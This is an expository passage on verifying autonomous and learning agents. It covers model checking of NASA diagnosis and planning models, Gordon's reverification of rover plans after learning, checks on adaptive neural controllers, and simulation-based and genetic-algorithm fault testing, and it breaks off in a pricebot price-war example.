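A common fault in these models is that the rules for a component conflict or leave a gap. Suppose one rule moves a closed valve to "open" when the command is "open", and another keeps it in "closed" when the power is off. If someone sends the command with the power off, the model requires the valve to be in two modes at once. For each mode, the translator can generate one property stating that no two of its rules ever apply together and another stating that at least one always applies. Engineers can also check that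 the spacecraft can reach every mode. Looking for deadlocks would be pointless because some component can always fail, which changes the state.

Such models can have an enormous number of states. The valve has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations of mode, command and flow before rules exclude any, so 30 independent valves would have about $10^{50}$. A model of a plant for making spacecraft fuel from the Martian atmosphere had about that many states, and SMV could check it in less than a minute. SPIN, which visits states one by one, could not have covered so many.

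SMV instead describes sets of states by logical conditions. The condition "valve 1 is closed" covers every state in which that valve is closed, whatever the other components are doing. SMV uses each condition to calculate another that covers all the possible next states. This works well for Livingstone's models because they impose little order on events. In the fuel plant, every state could be reached from the start in at most three steps. In other systems, the conditions can become so complicated that the method loses its advantage.

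Pecheur and Simmons found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which had already gone through extensive conventional testing. NASA's Kennedy Space Center then used the translator for the fuel plant. The aim was to let ordinary engineers check their own models, but Pecheur, in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, recalls that the engineer in charge faced a steep learning curve. Although the translator handled the unfamiliar language, choosing properties and interpreting counterexamples still took skill.

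Even with a correct model, Livingstone could still give a wrong diagnosis if its reasoning program had errors. Pecheur and Simmons assumed that this program was sound, much as programmers trust their compiler. To test the program itself, Pecheur and colleagues later built Livingstone PathFinder, which runs it with a simulated device and tries every combination of commands and faults in a given script.

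If a stuck valve and a broken flow sensor produce the same readings, neither Livingstone nor any other reasoning program can tell which fault occurred. Pecheur describes a way to find such cases by checking two copies of the model side by side. The checker searches for a pair of runs with identical commands and readings in which one copy has a fault that the other lacks. If it finds such a pair, the engineers can add a sensor before launch.

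### Searching for bad plans

The Ames group also tried model checking on the kind of model the planner used. They translated a small robot model by hand for three model checkers and, according to Pecheur, found several flaws that testing had not identified. SMV took 0.05 seconds, and the other two took about 30 seconds each.

*Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes an automated translation to SPIN for a different planner, ASPEN. Engineers had usually tested ASPEN models by inspecting about 100 plans by hand, whereas SPIN could analyse billions. To obtain a plan, the engineer uses SPIN to check the claim that no plan of a certain kind exists. If one does exist, SPIN returns it as a counterexample.

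They demonstrated this with a rover that drills for samples, sends the results to a spacecraft and recharges its battery. They first asked for any plan that ends with sending results. SPIN produced one in which the rover sent its results before drilling, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full. After they added this requirement, SPIN found no plan. The rover started with 75 units of power and could gain 25 by charging. Drilling and sending used all 100, but another rule kept the battery from falling below 10. When they raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, SPIN found a sensible plan. A final search confirmed that the rover could no longer send results without drilling first.

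When the Remote Agent's planner ran out of time, this kind of search could have helped the testers find out whether a valid plan existed. SPIN considers only the order of activities and ignores their durations, so it may find plans that would not fit the schedule. But if it completes its search and finds no plan even ignoring durations, no valid plan exists, provided that the translation is accurate.

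The ASPEN work checks the model but not the planner. The planner looks for one good plan and skips most possibilities, so it may miss a plan that SPIN shows is possible. A bug in its search program could also make it produce a plan that violates the model, so testers would still need a plan checker to catch such plans.

### What an exhaustive search can miss

A model checker may run out of memory before it has searched every state. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes an attempt to check the specification of an aircraft's guidance system. The specification had too many states for an exhaustive search, so the engineers ran a partial one. A counterexample from a partial search is as valid as any other, but if the search finds nothing, a fault may still exist in the states it did not reach.

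Engineers can make a model smaller by leaving out details, but they may also leave out the fault. In 1997, every error found in the model was also in the Lisp code, so the model produced no false alarms, but this does not show how many real errors it omitted. The group made most of its simplifications informally, without proving that they preserved the bugs. Limiting the number of tasks carries a similar risk. Pecheur warns that a property may hold for a system with four components and fail for one with five.

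The model must also include the environment. SPIN found the daemon's fault only because the model allowed a signal to arrive while the daemon was busy. If the engineers had assumed that this never happened, SPIN would have searched every state and found nothing wrong.

Finally, the checker looks only for violations of the properties it is given. SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, so the group did not have to specify that check on that weekend in May. But they had to write the two 1997 properties themselves, with suggestions from the executive's programmers. If nobody thinks of a rule, such as a limit on wasted fuel, it goes unchecked in all 200,000 states.

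Pecheur compares model checking to testing, as a way to find faults and build confidence without absolute proof. Model checking covers many more orderings of events than tests can, but tests run the real code on real hardware, including the details that the model leaves out. A counterexample is more conclusive than a clean result because an engineer can trace it through the program and see whether the fault is real.

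### From Java programs to agents' decisions

The Ames group rebuilt Java PathFinder to work without SPIN. The new version ran compiled Java programs directly on its own virtual machine, which could store a program's state, return to it and try another ordering. Engineers could then check the program itself, although they often still had to simplify it and model its environment. Lowry reports that the group analysed 30 lines of code per person per day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. At the higher rate, a person could analyse the executive's 10,000 lines in two working weeks. The figures come from the group's own work and may not apply to engineers new to the tool, or to programs that are harder to simplify.

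Most programming languages for agents run on top of Java, so other researchers could build on Java PathFinder. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe an extension for agents that have explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They check the decisions of the agent without trying to predict their effects in the real world. One of their properties is

$$B(\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathrm{bad}) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\neg I\varphi$$

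where $B$ means that the agent believes something and $I$ that it intends something. If the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ will eventually lead to something bad, it must never intend $\varphi$.

Fisher and colleagues argue for checking whether an agent chooses competently given the information it has, because nobody can model the real world precisely and people judge each other's choices the same way. This also keeps the search manageable, because an agent's high-level decisions depend on facts like "the battery is low" and not on the exact voltage. But a rover that drives into soft sand because it wrongly believes the ground is firm would pass this check. Fisher and colleagues therefore combine model checking of the decisions with mathematical analysis and simulation of the control system, and with tests of the hardware in real environments.

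A different approach is to check an agent's commands after it has chosen them. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "telecommand verifier", a program on board a satellite that checks whether a sequence of instructions is safe before the satellite executes it. Such a verifier could have checked the Remote Agent's commands in flight. Its designers would have had to supply an accurate model of the spacecraft, and the verifier would have had to finish its check before the commands were due.

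## Checking agents that continue to learn

When an agent changes its plan by learning, a model checker has to search the new plan. Agents on another planet would have to run this check themselves, and Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied how they could do it quickly enough to keep working. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998) introduced the idea of learning steps that provably preserve a required property. Her 2000 paper developed this into a scheme for what she called "Asimovian" agents, after the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

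In Gordon's scheme, an evolutionary algorithm or a human designer first produces a plan, and a model checker verifies it before release. After release, the agent makes small changes to the plan one at a time and reverifies it after each change. If the new plan violates a property, the agent can return to the old plan and try another change, or repair the new one, though Gordon left methods of repair to later work. The old plan still satisfies the properties, but it may no longer suit the conditions that led the agent to change it.

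She considered two kinds of property. An *invariance* property, $\Box\,\neg p$, means that $p$ never happens. A *response* property, $\Box\,(p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$, means that whenever a trigger $p$ happens, a response $q$ eventually follows.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's main example has three agents on a planet. A far rover collects samples and data and delivers them to a relay rover. The relay rover takes them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton. At every time step, all three agents act at once, observe each other's actions, and move to their next states.

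| Agent and state | Allowed actions | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far rover, collecting | Collect or deliver | Collecting if it collected while the relay rover delivered, otherwise delivering |
| Far rover, delivering | Deliver | Collecting if the relay rover delivered, otherwise delivering |
| Relay rover, receiving | Receive | Delivering if the far rover delivered while the lander transmitted, otherwise receiving |
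| Relay rover, delivering | Deliver | Delivering if the lander transmitted, otherwise receiving |
| Lander, transmitting | Transmit or pause | Transmitting if the relay rover delivered; otherwise receiving after a transmission, or pausing after a pause |
| Lander, receiving | Receive | Receiving if the relay rover delivered, otherwise transmitting |
| Lander, pausing | Pause | Transmitting if the relay rover delivered, otherwise receiving |

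One property is that the relay rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then have to take in new data while sending old data. To check this, a model checker combines the three plans into a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, each consisting of one state per agent. The far rover starts in collecting, the relay rover starts in receiving, and the lander may start in any state. From these starting states, the agents can reach only seven of the 12 joint states.

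The relay rover is delivering in just one of those seven states. It enters that state when the far rover delivers while the lander transmits, and the same step moves the lander from transmitting to receiving. The lander can't transmit from its receiving state, so the property holds. The plans also have the response property that if the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander learns to delete the action "transmit", so it can only pause in its transmitting state. The relay rover still can't deliver during a transmission, because the lander no longer transmits. Gordon shows that deleting an action never requires reverification.

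But the relay rover starts delivering only when it detects the lander transmitting, so after this change it never delivers anything. The response property still holds, because the lander keeps returning to its receiving state and performing the action "receive", even though nothing arrives. Both properties therefore hold after a change that stops the mission from collecting samples at the lander.

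An engineer might try to prevent this by requiring that every delivery by the far rover eventually be followed by one from the relay rover. The original plans don't satisfy that property either, since they allow the lander to always pause instead of transmitting. Deletion preserves any property that holds in every run, but it can remove the runs in which the agents do something useful.

A different change breaks the first property. Suppose the lander has a backlog of data and learns to stay in its transmitting state after a transmission instead of moving to receiving. If the far rover delivers during a transmission, the relay rover moves to delivering as before, but the lander stays in its transmitting state. At the next step the relay rover must deliver, and the lander may transmit at the same time. If the lander keeps transmitting, it never receives, which also violates the response property.

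### Which changes need no check

Gordon classified the possible changes to an automaton and asked whether each could violate a property that had held before. Her proof for deletions is short. Let $L(S)$ be the set of all action sequences that a plan $S$ allows. If $S'$ is the same plan with some moves removed, then $S$ already allowed every sequence that $S'$ allows:

$$L(S') \subseteq L(S)$$

If every sequence in $L(S)$ satisfies a property, so does every sequence in $L(S')$. The proof works for plans of any size and for any property of action sequences. It covers only infinite sequences, so an agent that reached a dead end after a trigger would not count as violating a response property. Gordon rules out dead ends by assuming that the learner always leaves the agent a next move.

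Adding a move is never safe without a check, because the new move may include a forbidden action. Widening the condition for an existing move so that more actions lead to it requires a check for the same reason.

The remaining changes redirect a move, so that the same action leads to a different state. If the new destination is the state where the move starts, or one the agent could already reach from there in one step, the change makes no new action or state reachable. It therefore can't violate an invariance property, but it can violate a response property. In Gordon's counterexample, an action $a$ must eventually be followed by $d$. At first, $a$ takes the agent from state 2 to state 3, and $d$ comes later. After the change, $a$ leads back to state 2, so the agent can repeat $a$ forever. If $a$ is drilling a sample and $d$ is storing it, the agent may keep drilling without ever storing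 a sample.

| Learned change | Invariance | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a move or action, or narrow a condition | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect a move to the same state or one already a single step away | Safe in a single plan, but not if agents have separate plans | Needs a check |
| Redirect a move to any other state | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| Add a move or action, or widen a condition | Needs a check | Needs a check |

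The lander's backlog shows why separate plans matter. Staying in the transmitting state makes nothing new reachable in the lander's own plan, but in the joint plan it makes a new combination reachable, in which the relay rover delivers while the lander transmits. Only the changes in the first row stay safe when each agent learns on its own.

Gordon uses a power shortage in New York in 1991 to illustrate how far the effects of a local change can spread. By her account, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This caused an overload that cut off AT&T's power, and the failure spread to the national telephone network and air traffic control. People made that change, but she expected software agents to make similar ones.

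### Rechecking only what changed

When a change has no guarantee, the agents can search the whole joint plan again, but Gordon wrote faster algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. If the lander changes where an action leads from one of its states, any new behaviour must begin with that action in a joint state that includes that lander state. The search can start from those joint states and skip any that the agents could not reach before the change.

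Widening a condition in a single joint plan is even easier to check, because the move still leads to a state the agents could already reach. For an invariance property, the algorithm only checks whether any of the newly allowed actions is forbidden. For a response property, it compares the old and new actions on that one move. For example, it rejects every new action that is a trigger, without checking whether a response follows.

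Gordon timed the algorithms on a Sun workstation with randomly generated plans for three agents. The larger plans had 45 states per agent, which gives 91,125 joint states, with 12 possible joint actions. She made one random change per run and averaged the times over 30 runs. For the larger plans, the times to rebuild the joint plan where necessary and recheck it were:

| Change and property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental check | Speed-up |
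| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any destination, invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0011 s | About 350 times |
| Any destination, response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | About 8 times |
| Widened condition, invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| Widened condition, response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

(In the first row, Gordon gives a total of 0.0018 seconds for the incremental check, but this counts the time for rebuilding the joint plan twice.)

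She describes the last result as a half-billion-fold speed-up. Much of that is due to the baseline, a full recheck that took 48 minutes because it looked for every violation and found about 12,550 per run on average. An agent deciding whether to keep a change needs to determine only whether there is at least one violation. A search that stopped at the first one would probably take about as long as the full recheck in the second row, which took 0.77 seconds on equally large plans with no violations. The fast algorithm is still about 130,000 times as fast as that recheck.

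The fast algorithm never accepts a change that violates the response property, but it also rejects many safe ones. Gordon reports that 50% of its predictions for the larger plans were false alarms, up from 33% for plans with 25 states per agent. The algorithm rejected 22 of the 30 changes to the larger plans. If the 50% refers to all 30 predictions, 15 of those rejections were wrong, and the algorithm accepted only eight of the 23 safe changes.

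Gordon replies that an agent can try a long series of changes in less time than one full recheck takes. This is a good answer if many different changes would help, but a weaker one if the agent needs a particular change to work around a broken part, because trying that change again will produce the same rejection. She also suggests running a slower, more complete check whenever the fast one rejects a change, which would solve this problem but lose some of the time saved.

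The experiments provide little evidence about how often learning causes violations. Gordon built the initial plans without forbidden actions or triggers, which guaranteed that the properties held at the start. This was reasonable for her purpose, which was to measure the speed of the checks.

### When the plans are too large or the agents see too little

A fourth agent with 45 states would increase the number of joint states from 91,125 to about 4.1 million, and a fifth would increase it to about 185 million. Incremental checks help, but in the worst case the general ones take as long as a full search, because a single change can affect everything that comes after it. Kinds of changes that have been proven safe avoid this problem because nobody has to build the joint plan. A large team of agents could therefore restrict itself to deletions, but it would then lose options without gaining new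 ones.

The agents must also observe each other perfectly, and Gordon assumes that they communicate any action the others cannot see. If the relay rover receives while the far rover delivers and the lander transmits, the lander might mistakenly register that the relay rover delivered. The lander then stays in its transmitting state while the relay rover moves to delivering. At the next step they can violate the first property, although neither has learned anything and both have followed plans that passed the check. A similar error occurred in the Remote Agent's second run, when a lost message left it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state.

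Even with perfect observation, the lander may receive too late, because Gordon's method can express "eventually" but not "within ten minutes". The method also has no probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million sequence like any other. Gordon lists both as limitations. The checks also cover only actions, so a rover that performs the action "deliver" but drops the sample on the ground violates neither property.

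Gordon implemented the rover example in software, with agents that take turns learning. She also tried reverification in a board game in which one of two players evolves its strategy, and reported that the method looked easy to extend to such cases. The method seems best suited to the top level of an agent, where a few dozen states may be enough to describe which task comes next. Engineers were more likely to use neural networks for steering or balancing a vehicle, and these have no list of states and moves for a checker to search.

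### Networks trained before release

NASA's workshop of December 2000 included a session on adaptive control, most of it about neural networks. The participants relied on black-box tests and statistics to check networks that stop learning before release. Slides by Pecheur and colleagues summarise a talk on such networks by Rodger Knaus of the company Instant Recall. One of his examples was a network that detects when a driver is getting sleepy.

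Knaus pointed out that some applications run billions of times, which exposes rare errors. If a million cars each used the sleepiness detector once a second for an hour a day, the detector would make 3.6 billion decisions a day. At one error per million decisions, it would make 3,600 errors a day. Under the $3/n$ rule, testers would need about three million independent test cases without an error to show that the error rate is below one in a million.

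He also asked how engineers should choose the best of several trained networks. If they run all the networks on the same test cases and take the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too optimistic. Suppose 20 networks are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. On 100 test cases, the top scorer will typically get about 95% right by luck. The engineers need to test the chosen network on new cases to find out how good it is.

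Even a fair test score does not measure how a network performs in unfamiliar situations. Engineers can use the wrappers of ordinary code mentioned earlier for those situations. The simplest wrapper records the lowest and highest value of each input during training. If an input later falls outside these limits, the wrapper ignores the network's output and switches to something else.

Engineers can test such a wrapper easily, but it may let unfamiliar combinations through. If the sleepiness detector was trained on fast driving by day and slow driving by night, fast driving by night is within the limits for both speed and time of day. A stricter wrapper could require each new input to be close to some training example, but engineers must then decide how close. They also need a safe alternative for when the wrapper rejects an input. A sleepiness detector can report that it is not working, but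 an aircraft needs another controller that can fly it.

The participants also suggested using learned functions that are easier to analyse than ordinary neural networks. One technique presented at the workshop builds its function from hyperplanes (flat surfaces in any number of dimensions). If the function is flat over a box-shaped region of inputs, its largest and smallest values there are at the corners. With ten inputs, an engineer could check 1,024 corners and know that the output stays within limits everywhere in the region. Pecheur and colleagues report the hope that networks built from a hierarchy of such pieces could be flexible enough to be useful and still simple enough to analyse, but they report no example of a network that achieved both.

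### Checking a network after every update

The participants saw three possible approaches to a network that continues to learn in use. One was to keep verifying the system as it changes, as Gordon's agents do with their plans. For a network, this would usually have to be done with a set of tests. If the network updates its weights ten times a second and each test takes a millisecond, there is time for 100 tests between updates. A network that passes them all could still have a failure rate as high as 3%.

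Slower updates leave time for more tests, but the risk of accepting a faulty version accumulates with each update. Suppose the system accepts an update only if the new version passes 300 fresh test cases. A version that fails in just over 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing. If the system tests 100 such versions, it is almost certain to accept at least one.

To keep the total risk at 5%, each update can carry a risk of only 0.05%, which requires about 760 cases per update instead of 300. That increase is modest, but it is harder to obtain fresh cases that resemble the situations the agent is about to meet, especially if the agent is learning because those situations have changed. Gordon's proofs avoid this cumulative risk, because a change proved safe is safe every time the agent makes it.

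### Proving that learning stays within limits

Another approach was to show that a system is safe at the start and then prove that learning can't take it out of the safe region. A very simple controller illustrates what this involves. Suppose an aircraft should fly with its wings level, and $x_t$ is its bank angle in degrees at time step $t$. The controller makes a correction of $w$ times the angle, and the aircraft responds with strength $b$, which is 1 when nothing is damaged. The next angle is then

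$$x_{t+1} = (1 - b\,w)\,x_t$$

Learning may change $w$, but ordinary code keeps it between 0.5 and 1.5. With $b = 1$, the factor in brackets is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the angle shrinks by at least half at every step, whatever the controller learns.

The proof depends on $b$. Suppose that $w$ is 1.5 when damage makes the aircraft respond one and a half times as strongly. The factor becomes 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the aircraft rolls from side to side and the angle grows by a quarter at each step. An initial angle of 10 degrees exceeds 30 degrees after five steps. The controller can recover by learning to use $w = 1$, which gives a factor of −0.5, but it needs time to detect the change in the aircraft.

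This delay is essentially why the workshop participants suspected the problem might be unsolvable as stated, even if a system could detect a dramatic change statistically. They thought gradual wear was much easier to handle than a sudden hardware failure. If $b$ rises slowly from 1 to 1.5, the controller can reduce $w$ before the angle starts to grow.

Engineers can still prove something useful if they limit the possible damage in advance. If they keep $w$ between 0.5 and 1.2, the angle shrinks at every step for any $b$ between, say, 0.5 and 1.6, whether $b$ is constant or changing. However, the controller can then no longer use higher values of $w$, which might be better if damage made the aircraft respond weakly. The participants similarly suggested modelling both the learning process and changes in the environment to work out which restrictions would keep the system safe.

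The proposed limit on how quickly a network's weights can change would make no difference in the wing example. But when several variables affect each other, switching quickly between two settings can make a system unstable even if each setting is stable by itself. Limiting the rate of change can prevent this, although it also slows recovery after damage.

The remaining approach was to certify a whole class of systems. If engineers could prove that every network with a particular structure was safe, whatever data it learned from, any such network could learn freely. Such proofs are easy for very simple properties. If a network's final step limits rudder commands to five degrees either way, training cannot produce a larger command. But the network could still command five degrees in the wrong direction, and ruling that out for every possible set of weights would mean giving it much less to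 learn.

Don Soloway of NASA Ames, another speaker at the workshop, was working on a neural flight controller that was much more complicated than the wing example. His method, predictive control, uses a model of the aircraft to predict the effects of possible control movements and chooses those that minimize a cost function. At first, this function measures how far the aircraft departs from the desired path. As wind-tunnel tests reveal more effects, engineers add terms for them, such as the limits of the actuators that move the control surfaces. Soloway's version used a neural network in place of the aircraft model, which made it even harder to analyze.

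According to the slides, Soloway gave a flight-simulator example but said that the mathematics of stability "lags years behind demonstrated controllers". Engineers could wait for a proof of stability, or use the controller only where a simpler one could take over.

### Later work on safe learning

A separate meeting on dependable computing at NASA Ames soon afterwards came to a similarly cautious view. Its working group on formal methods described the verification of autonomous and adaptive systems as a long-term problem, with a horizon of at least 20 years. (The workshop report dates this meeting to January 2000, but the slides give January 2001, which fits better with its use as a comparison after the workshop.)

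Nearly two decades later, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) presented a general framework for designing learning algorithms that avoid behaviour specified as undesirable. The restriction is built into the algorithm, so designers do not have to rely only on checking afterwards what it has learned. In experiments, these algorithms avoided dangerous behaviour that standard ones caused.

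This approach is closer to the workshop's idea of restricting learning than to testing a network after each update. The experiments show that it can work on the problems tried, but they do not prove that an agent will remain safe while it adapts to sudden damage. The framework is meant to make undesirable behaviour easier to specify, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to include. In Gordon's example, they would have to include a relay rover waiting forever with the samples on board.

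## Simulated worlds and automated searches for failure

Gordon's two rovers and lander had only 12 joint states, so a model checker could search them all. An agent that lands an aircraft or sets prices in a busy market has too many states for that, so developers often ran such agents in a simulated world and measured how well they did.

The Remote Agent's team used simulators mainly because spacecraft hardware was scarce, but simulated worlds are also useful for experiments. A tester can vary one feature of the world, such as how quickly things change, keep the rest the same, and repeat the run hundreds of times to measure how much that feature affects the agent's performance. A list of scenarios shows only which cases the agent passes.

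### Running the same world twice

Vincent, Horling and Lesser (1999), in *Experiences in Simulating Multi-Agent Systems Using TÆMS*, point out that a simulator gives researchers a predictable environment for debugging and lets them run repeated experiments to measure how well agents coordinate. Testers can repeat a run because the simulator takes its chance events from a random-number generator, and starting the generator from the same seed produces the same events.

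Running two versions of an agent in the same simulated worlds makes comparisons between them much more precise. Suppose the old version succeeds in 70 of 100 random worlds and the new version in 76 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so the new version may just have had easier worlds. If both versions instead run in the same 100 worlds, the new one might succeed in all 70 where the old one did, plus six more. If neither version were better, the chance that all six differences would favor the same version is only 1 in 32.

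The simulator's designer has to prevent an extra move by the agent from using up a random number that would otherwise have determined the weather, because the two versions of the agent would then no longer face the same weather.

### An experiment in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid, while holes appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version, in which the agent only had to reach the holes, to study how often an agent should reconsider its plan.

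Researchers varied how fast the simulated world changed, how long the agent needed to make a plan, and how many steps it took before planning again. A "bold" agent finished its plan before making another, while a "cautious" one made a new plan after every step. The researchers measured each agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points available.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly. Cautious agents could do better when it changed quickly, provided that planning took little time. For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units, while the cautious agent replans before every step and arrives after 30. If planning takes only 0.1 units, they arrive after 10.1 and 11 units, so the cautious agent is only 0.9 units slower. If the hole disappears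 after four steps, the bold agent still walks the remaining six, while the cautious agent turns to another hole.

The experimenters varied the speed of the world, so they could see at what speed the bold agent stopped being better than the other. A developer who had tested both agents only in a slow world would have concluded that the bold one was better.

### Whether the results transfer

Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen discussed experiments like this in "Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures" (*AI Magazine*, vol. 14, no. 4, 1993). They were optimistic that controlled experiments would make artificial intelligence a sounder science, but disagreed about how much a researcher could learn from a very simple world.

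Hanks was the most sceptical. In a passage quoted in the *Ecological Validity* section of Cohen's 1995 textbook on experimental methods, he says that the Tileworld agents were not significant progress in themselves. They had at most four basic actions, their goals were all of one kind, and they had "complete, perfect, and cost-free information about the world". Their planning methods worked only because the world was so simple. Anyone who thought the results mattered for more interesting agents therefore had to argue that the features of the world under study could be considered in isolation, and that the resulting principles would still apply without the simplifications.

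The free information affects the experiment on boldness. If looking at the grid took one unit of time, planning took 0.1 units, and an agent had to look each time it planned, the bold agent would reach the hole after 11.1 units and the cautious one after 21. The cautious agent may still be the better choice in a very fast world, but the world would have to change faster than when looking was free.

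Cohen presents the case for experiments through two imaginary friends, Fred and Abigail. When Fred objects that AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments, Abigail answers that psychologists experiment on people, who are complicated too. Random sampling can turn most factors into noise, so an experimenter doesn't have to hold every one constant. Fred's better objection is that varying one factor at a time gives only small results, each of which may apply only to the system tested.

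Cohen accepts both Abigail's point and Fred's concern. Psychologists had the same concern about the ecological validity of their own work, meaning an experiment's ability to show how people behave in the real world. Ulric Neisser complained in 1976 about experiments in which people saw an image for a tiny fraction of a second, with nothing before or after it. Cohen admits that even a well-designed experiment can be vacuous. He thinks the best protection is to start with a research question, because other researchers who ask similar questions will probably find the results interesting.

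This is good advice for choosing experiments, but it does not answer Hanks, since a result can interest many researchers and still be false outside Tileworld. I think agents in other environments probably should also reconsider more often when their world changes faster, because the reason for doing so doesn't depend on grids or holes. But the exact speed at which caution becomes the better strategy does not carry over, as the calculation with a penalty for looking shows. A developer deciding whether to release a particular agent usually needs that exact figure, and so has to simulate the agent's particular environment in much more detail.

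### Breeding fault scenarios

A detailed simulator allows far too many possible runs to try them all. The testers of the Remote Agent's planner chose most of their cases before seeing any results. Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993), in *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, used the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, they used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of faults that made the controller of a simulated autonomous vehicle behave in noteworthy ways.

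One of the test vehicles was a simulated jet that had to land itself on an aircraft carrier. Each fault scenario began with initial conditions, such as the wind and the distance to the ship, followed by a list of rules. Each rule specified a fault and the conditions that would trigger it. For example, the altimeter might read 10% too high when the aircraft was between 200 and 400 feet up.

The algorithm starts with a collection of such scenarios, runs each one in the simulator and gives it a score. It then makes a new collection with more copies of high-scoring scenarios than of low-scoring ones. It swaps parts between pairs of copies, so a new scenario may combine the wind from one with the altimeter fault from the other. It also makes small random changes, such as widening a range of altitudes. After many rounds, most of the surviving scenarios have high scores.

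The choice of score determines what the search looks for. Schultz and his co-workers looked for the smallest set of faults that made the vehicle perform badly, and also for the largest set that it could tolerate without much loss of performance. Suppose a tester rates each landing from 0 for a crash to 1 for a perfect landing. For the smallest harmful set, a simple score is

$$\frac{1-\text{landing quality}}{\text{number of faults}}$$

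A crash with four faults then scores 0.25, a crash with two faults scores 0.5, and a slightly rough landing with one fault, rated 0.7, scores 0.3. The crash with two faults is the most useful to the developer, because it shows how few faults can cause a crash. To find the largest tolerable set of faults, the tester can instead multiply the landing quality by the number of faults.

Such a search can be much faster than random testing, but only if the scores of harmless scenarios help locate the harmful ones. Suppose there are 20 possible faults and the aircraft crashes only if three particular ones occur together. There are 1,140 sets of three, so a tester who tries them in random order will need about 570 runs on average. If each of the three faults also makes the landing slightly rougher on its own, the tester can identify them in 20 runs by testing one fault at a time. A genetic algorithm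 is less systematic and would need more runs than that, but it uses the same information. If the three faults have no effect until all of them occur, every other set gets the same poor score, and the algorithm is no faster than random testing.

The controller's designer looked at some of the carrier-landing scenarios and said they gave him ideas for improving the controller. Because the search produced groups of similar scenarios, he could see a class of weaknesses, not just a single failure to patch. This is encouraging, but a designer's opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison with other ways of choosing tests.

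*Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* later compared two search methods with random testing on a simulated unmanned aircraft. The test cases again consisted of initial conditions and sequences of faults. One method was a genetic algorithm. The other built a quick-to-compute approximation of the simulator's results and used it to choose promising cases. The researchers also ran every combination of the chosen values, so they knew which cases were the hardest. Both methods did better than random testing at finding the single hardest case and a set of 50 hard ones.

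### A search or a fixed set of tests

All-pairs testing missed a bug in the Remote Agent's planner that depended on three quantities. An automated search might have found it by scoring each case on how long the planner took, since the planner had a time limit. The search could then have moved toward slower cases, trying values between those an engineer had picked. The scores could have guided the search only if the planner slowed down as the three quantities approached the harmful combination, rather than staying fast right up to the edge of the harmful range.

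A fixed set of test cases still has advantages. Testers can calculate beforehand which pairs of values it covers, and can run the same cases on every release to see whether the software has improved. A search generates different cases for each release, so a higher number of failures may mean that the software is worse or that the search happened to find more of them. Testers can get the benefits of both methods by adding the worst scenarios from each search to the fixed set.

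Because a search selects its test scenarios, its results do not show how often an agent will fail in use. If none of the generated scenarios ends in a crash, the agent may be very robust, or the search may have kept trying similar scenarios and missed the ones that cause crashes.

Nguyen, Perini and Tonella (2009) applied the idea to agents more generally in *Evolutionary Testing of Autonomous Software Agents*. They point out that an agent may react differently to the same input at different times because its goals and knowledge change. A tester therefore has to vary the whole situation in which the agent works and find demanding situations its developers have not thought of.

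One example was a cleaning agent at an airport. The test cases were different arrangements of its surroundings, such as the positions of rubbish, obstacles and charging points. The scores were based on what the agent's users care about. For example, users want the agent never to run out of power, so a tester can score each case by the lowest battery level the agent reaches. An agent that gets down to 40% in one airport and 3% in another has passed both tests, but the second airport is much closer to a failure, so the search will try more airports like it.

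This partly solves the problem of having no right answer to compare with. Winikoff could not easily specify what his rubbish robot should achieve without knowing the best route, but a tester can read a battery level without that knowledge. As with model checking, someone still has to decide what to look for.

### Price wars between sensible agents

These searches tested one agent at a time, but in a market, much of an agent's environment consists of other agents that respond to what it does. In *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald expected billions of trading agents on the internet and wanted researchers to use every available means to anticipate how they would interact. Their group at IBM did this partly by simulating markets.

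*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) studies a market in which shopbots compare sellers' prices for buyers and pricebots set prices for sellers. Some buyers use a shopbot and buy from the cheapest seller, while others pick a seller at random. One type of pricebot always chooses the price that would earn the most if the other sellers kept their present prices.

For example, two such sellers, A and B, might take turns changing their prices, one seller per day. Each item costs them 50 cents, and no buyer will pay more than 100 cents. Of 100 buyers a day, 60 go to the cheaper seller and 40 choose at random, so each seller gets 20 of those. A seller who undercuts the other by one cent therefore gets 80 buyers, and the more expensive seller gets 20.

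If B charges $p$ cents, A's best choice is either to charge $p-1$ and earn $80(p-51)$ cents a day, or to give up the bargain hunters, charge 100 and earn $20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$ cents. Undercutting pays as long as

$$80(p-51) > 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 63.5$$

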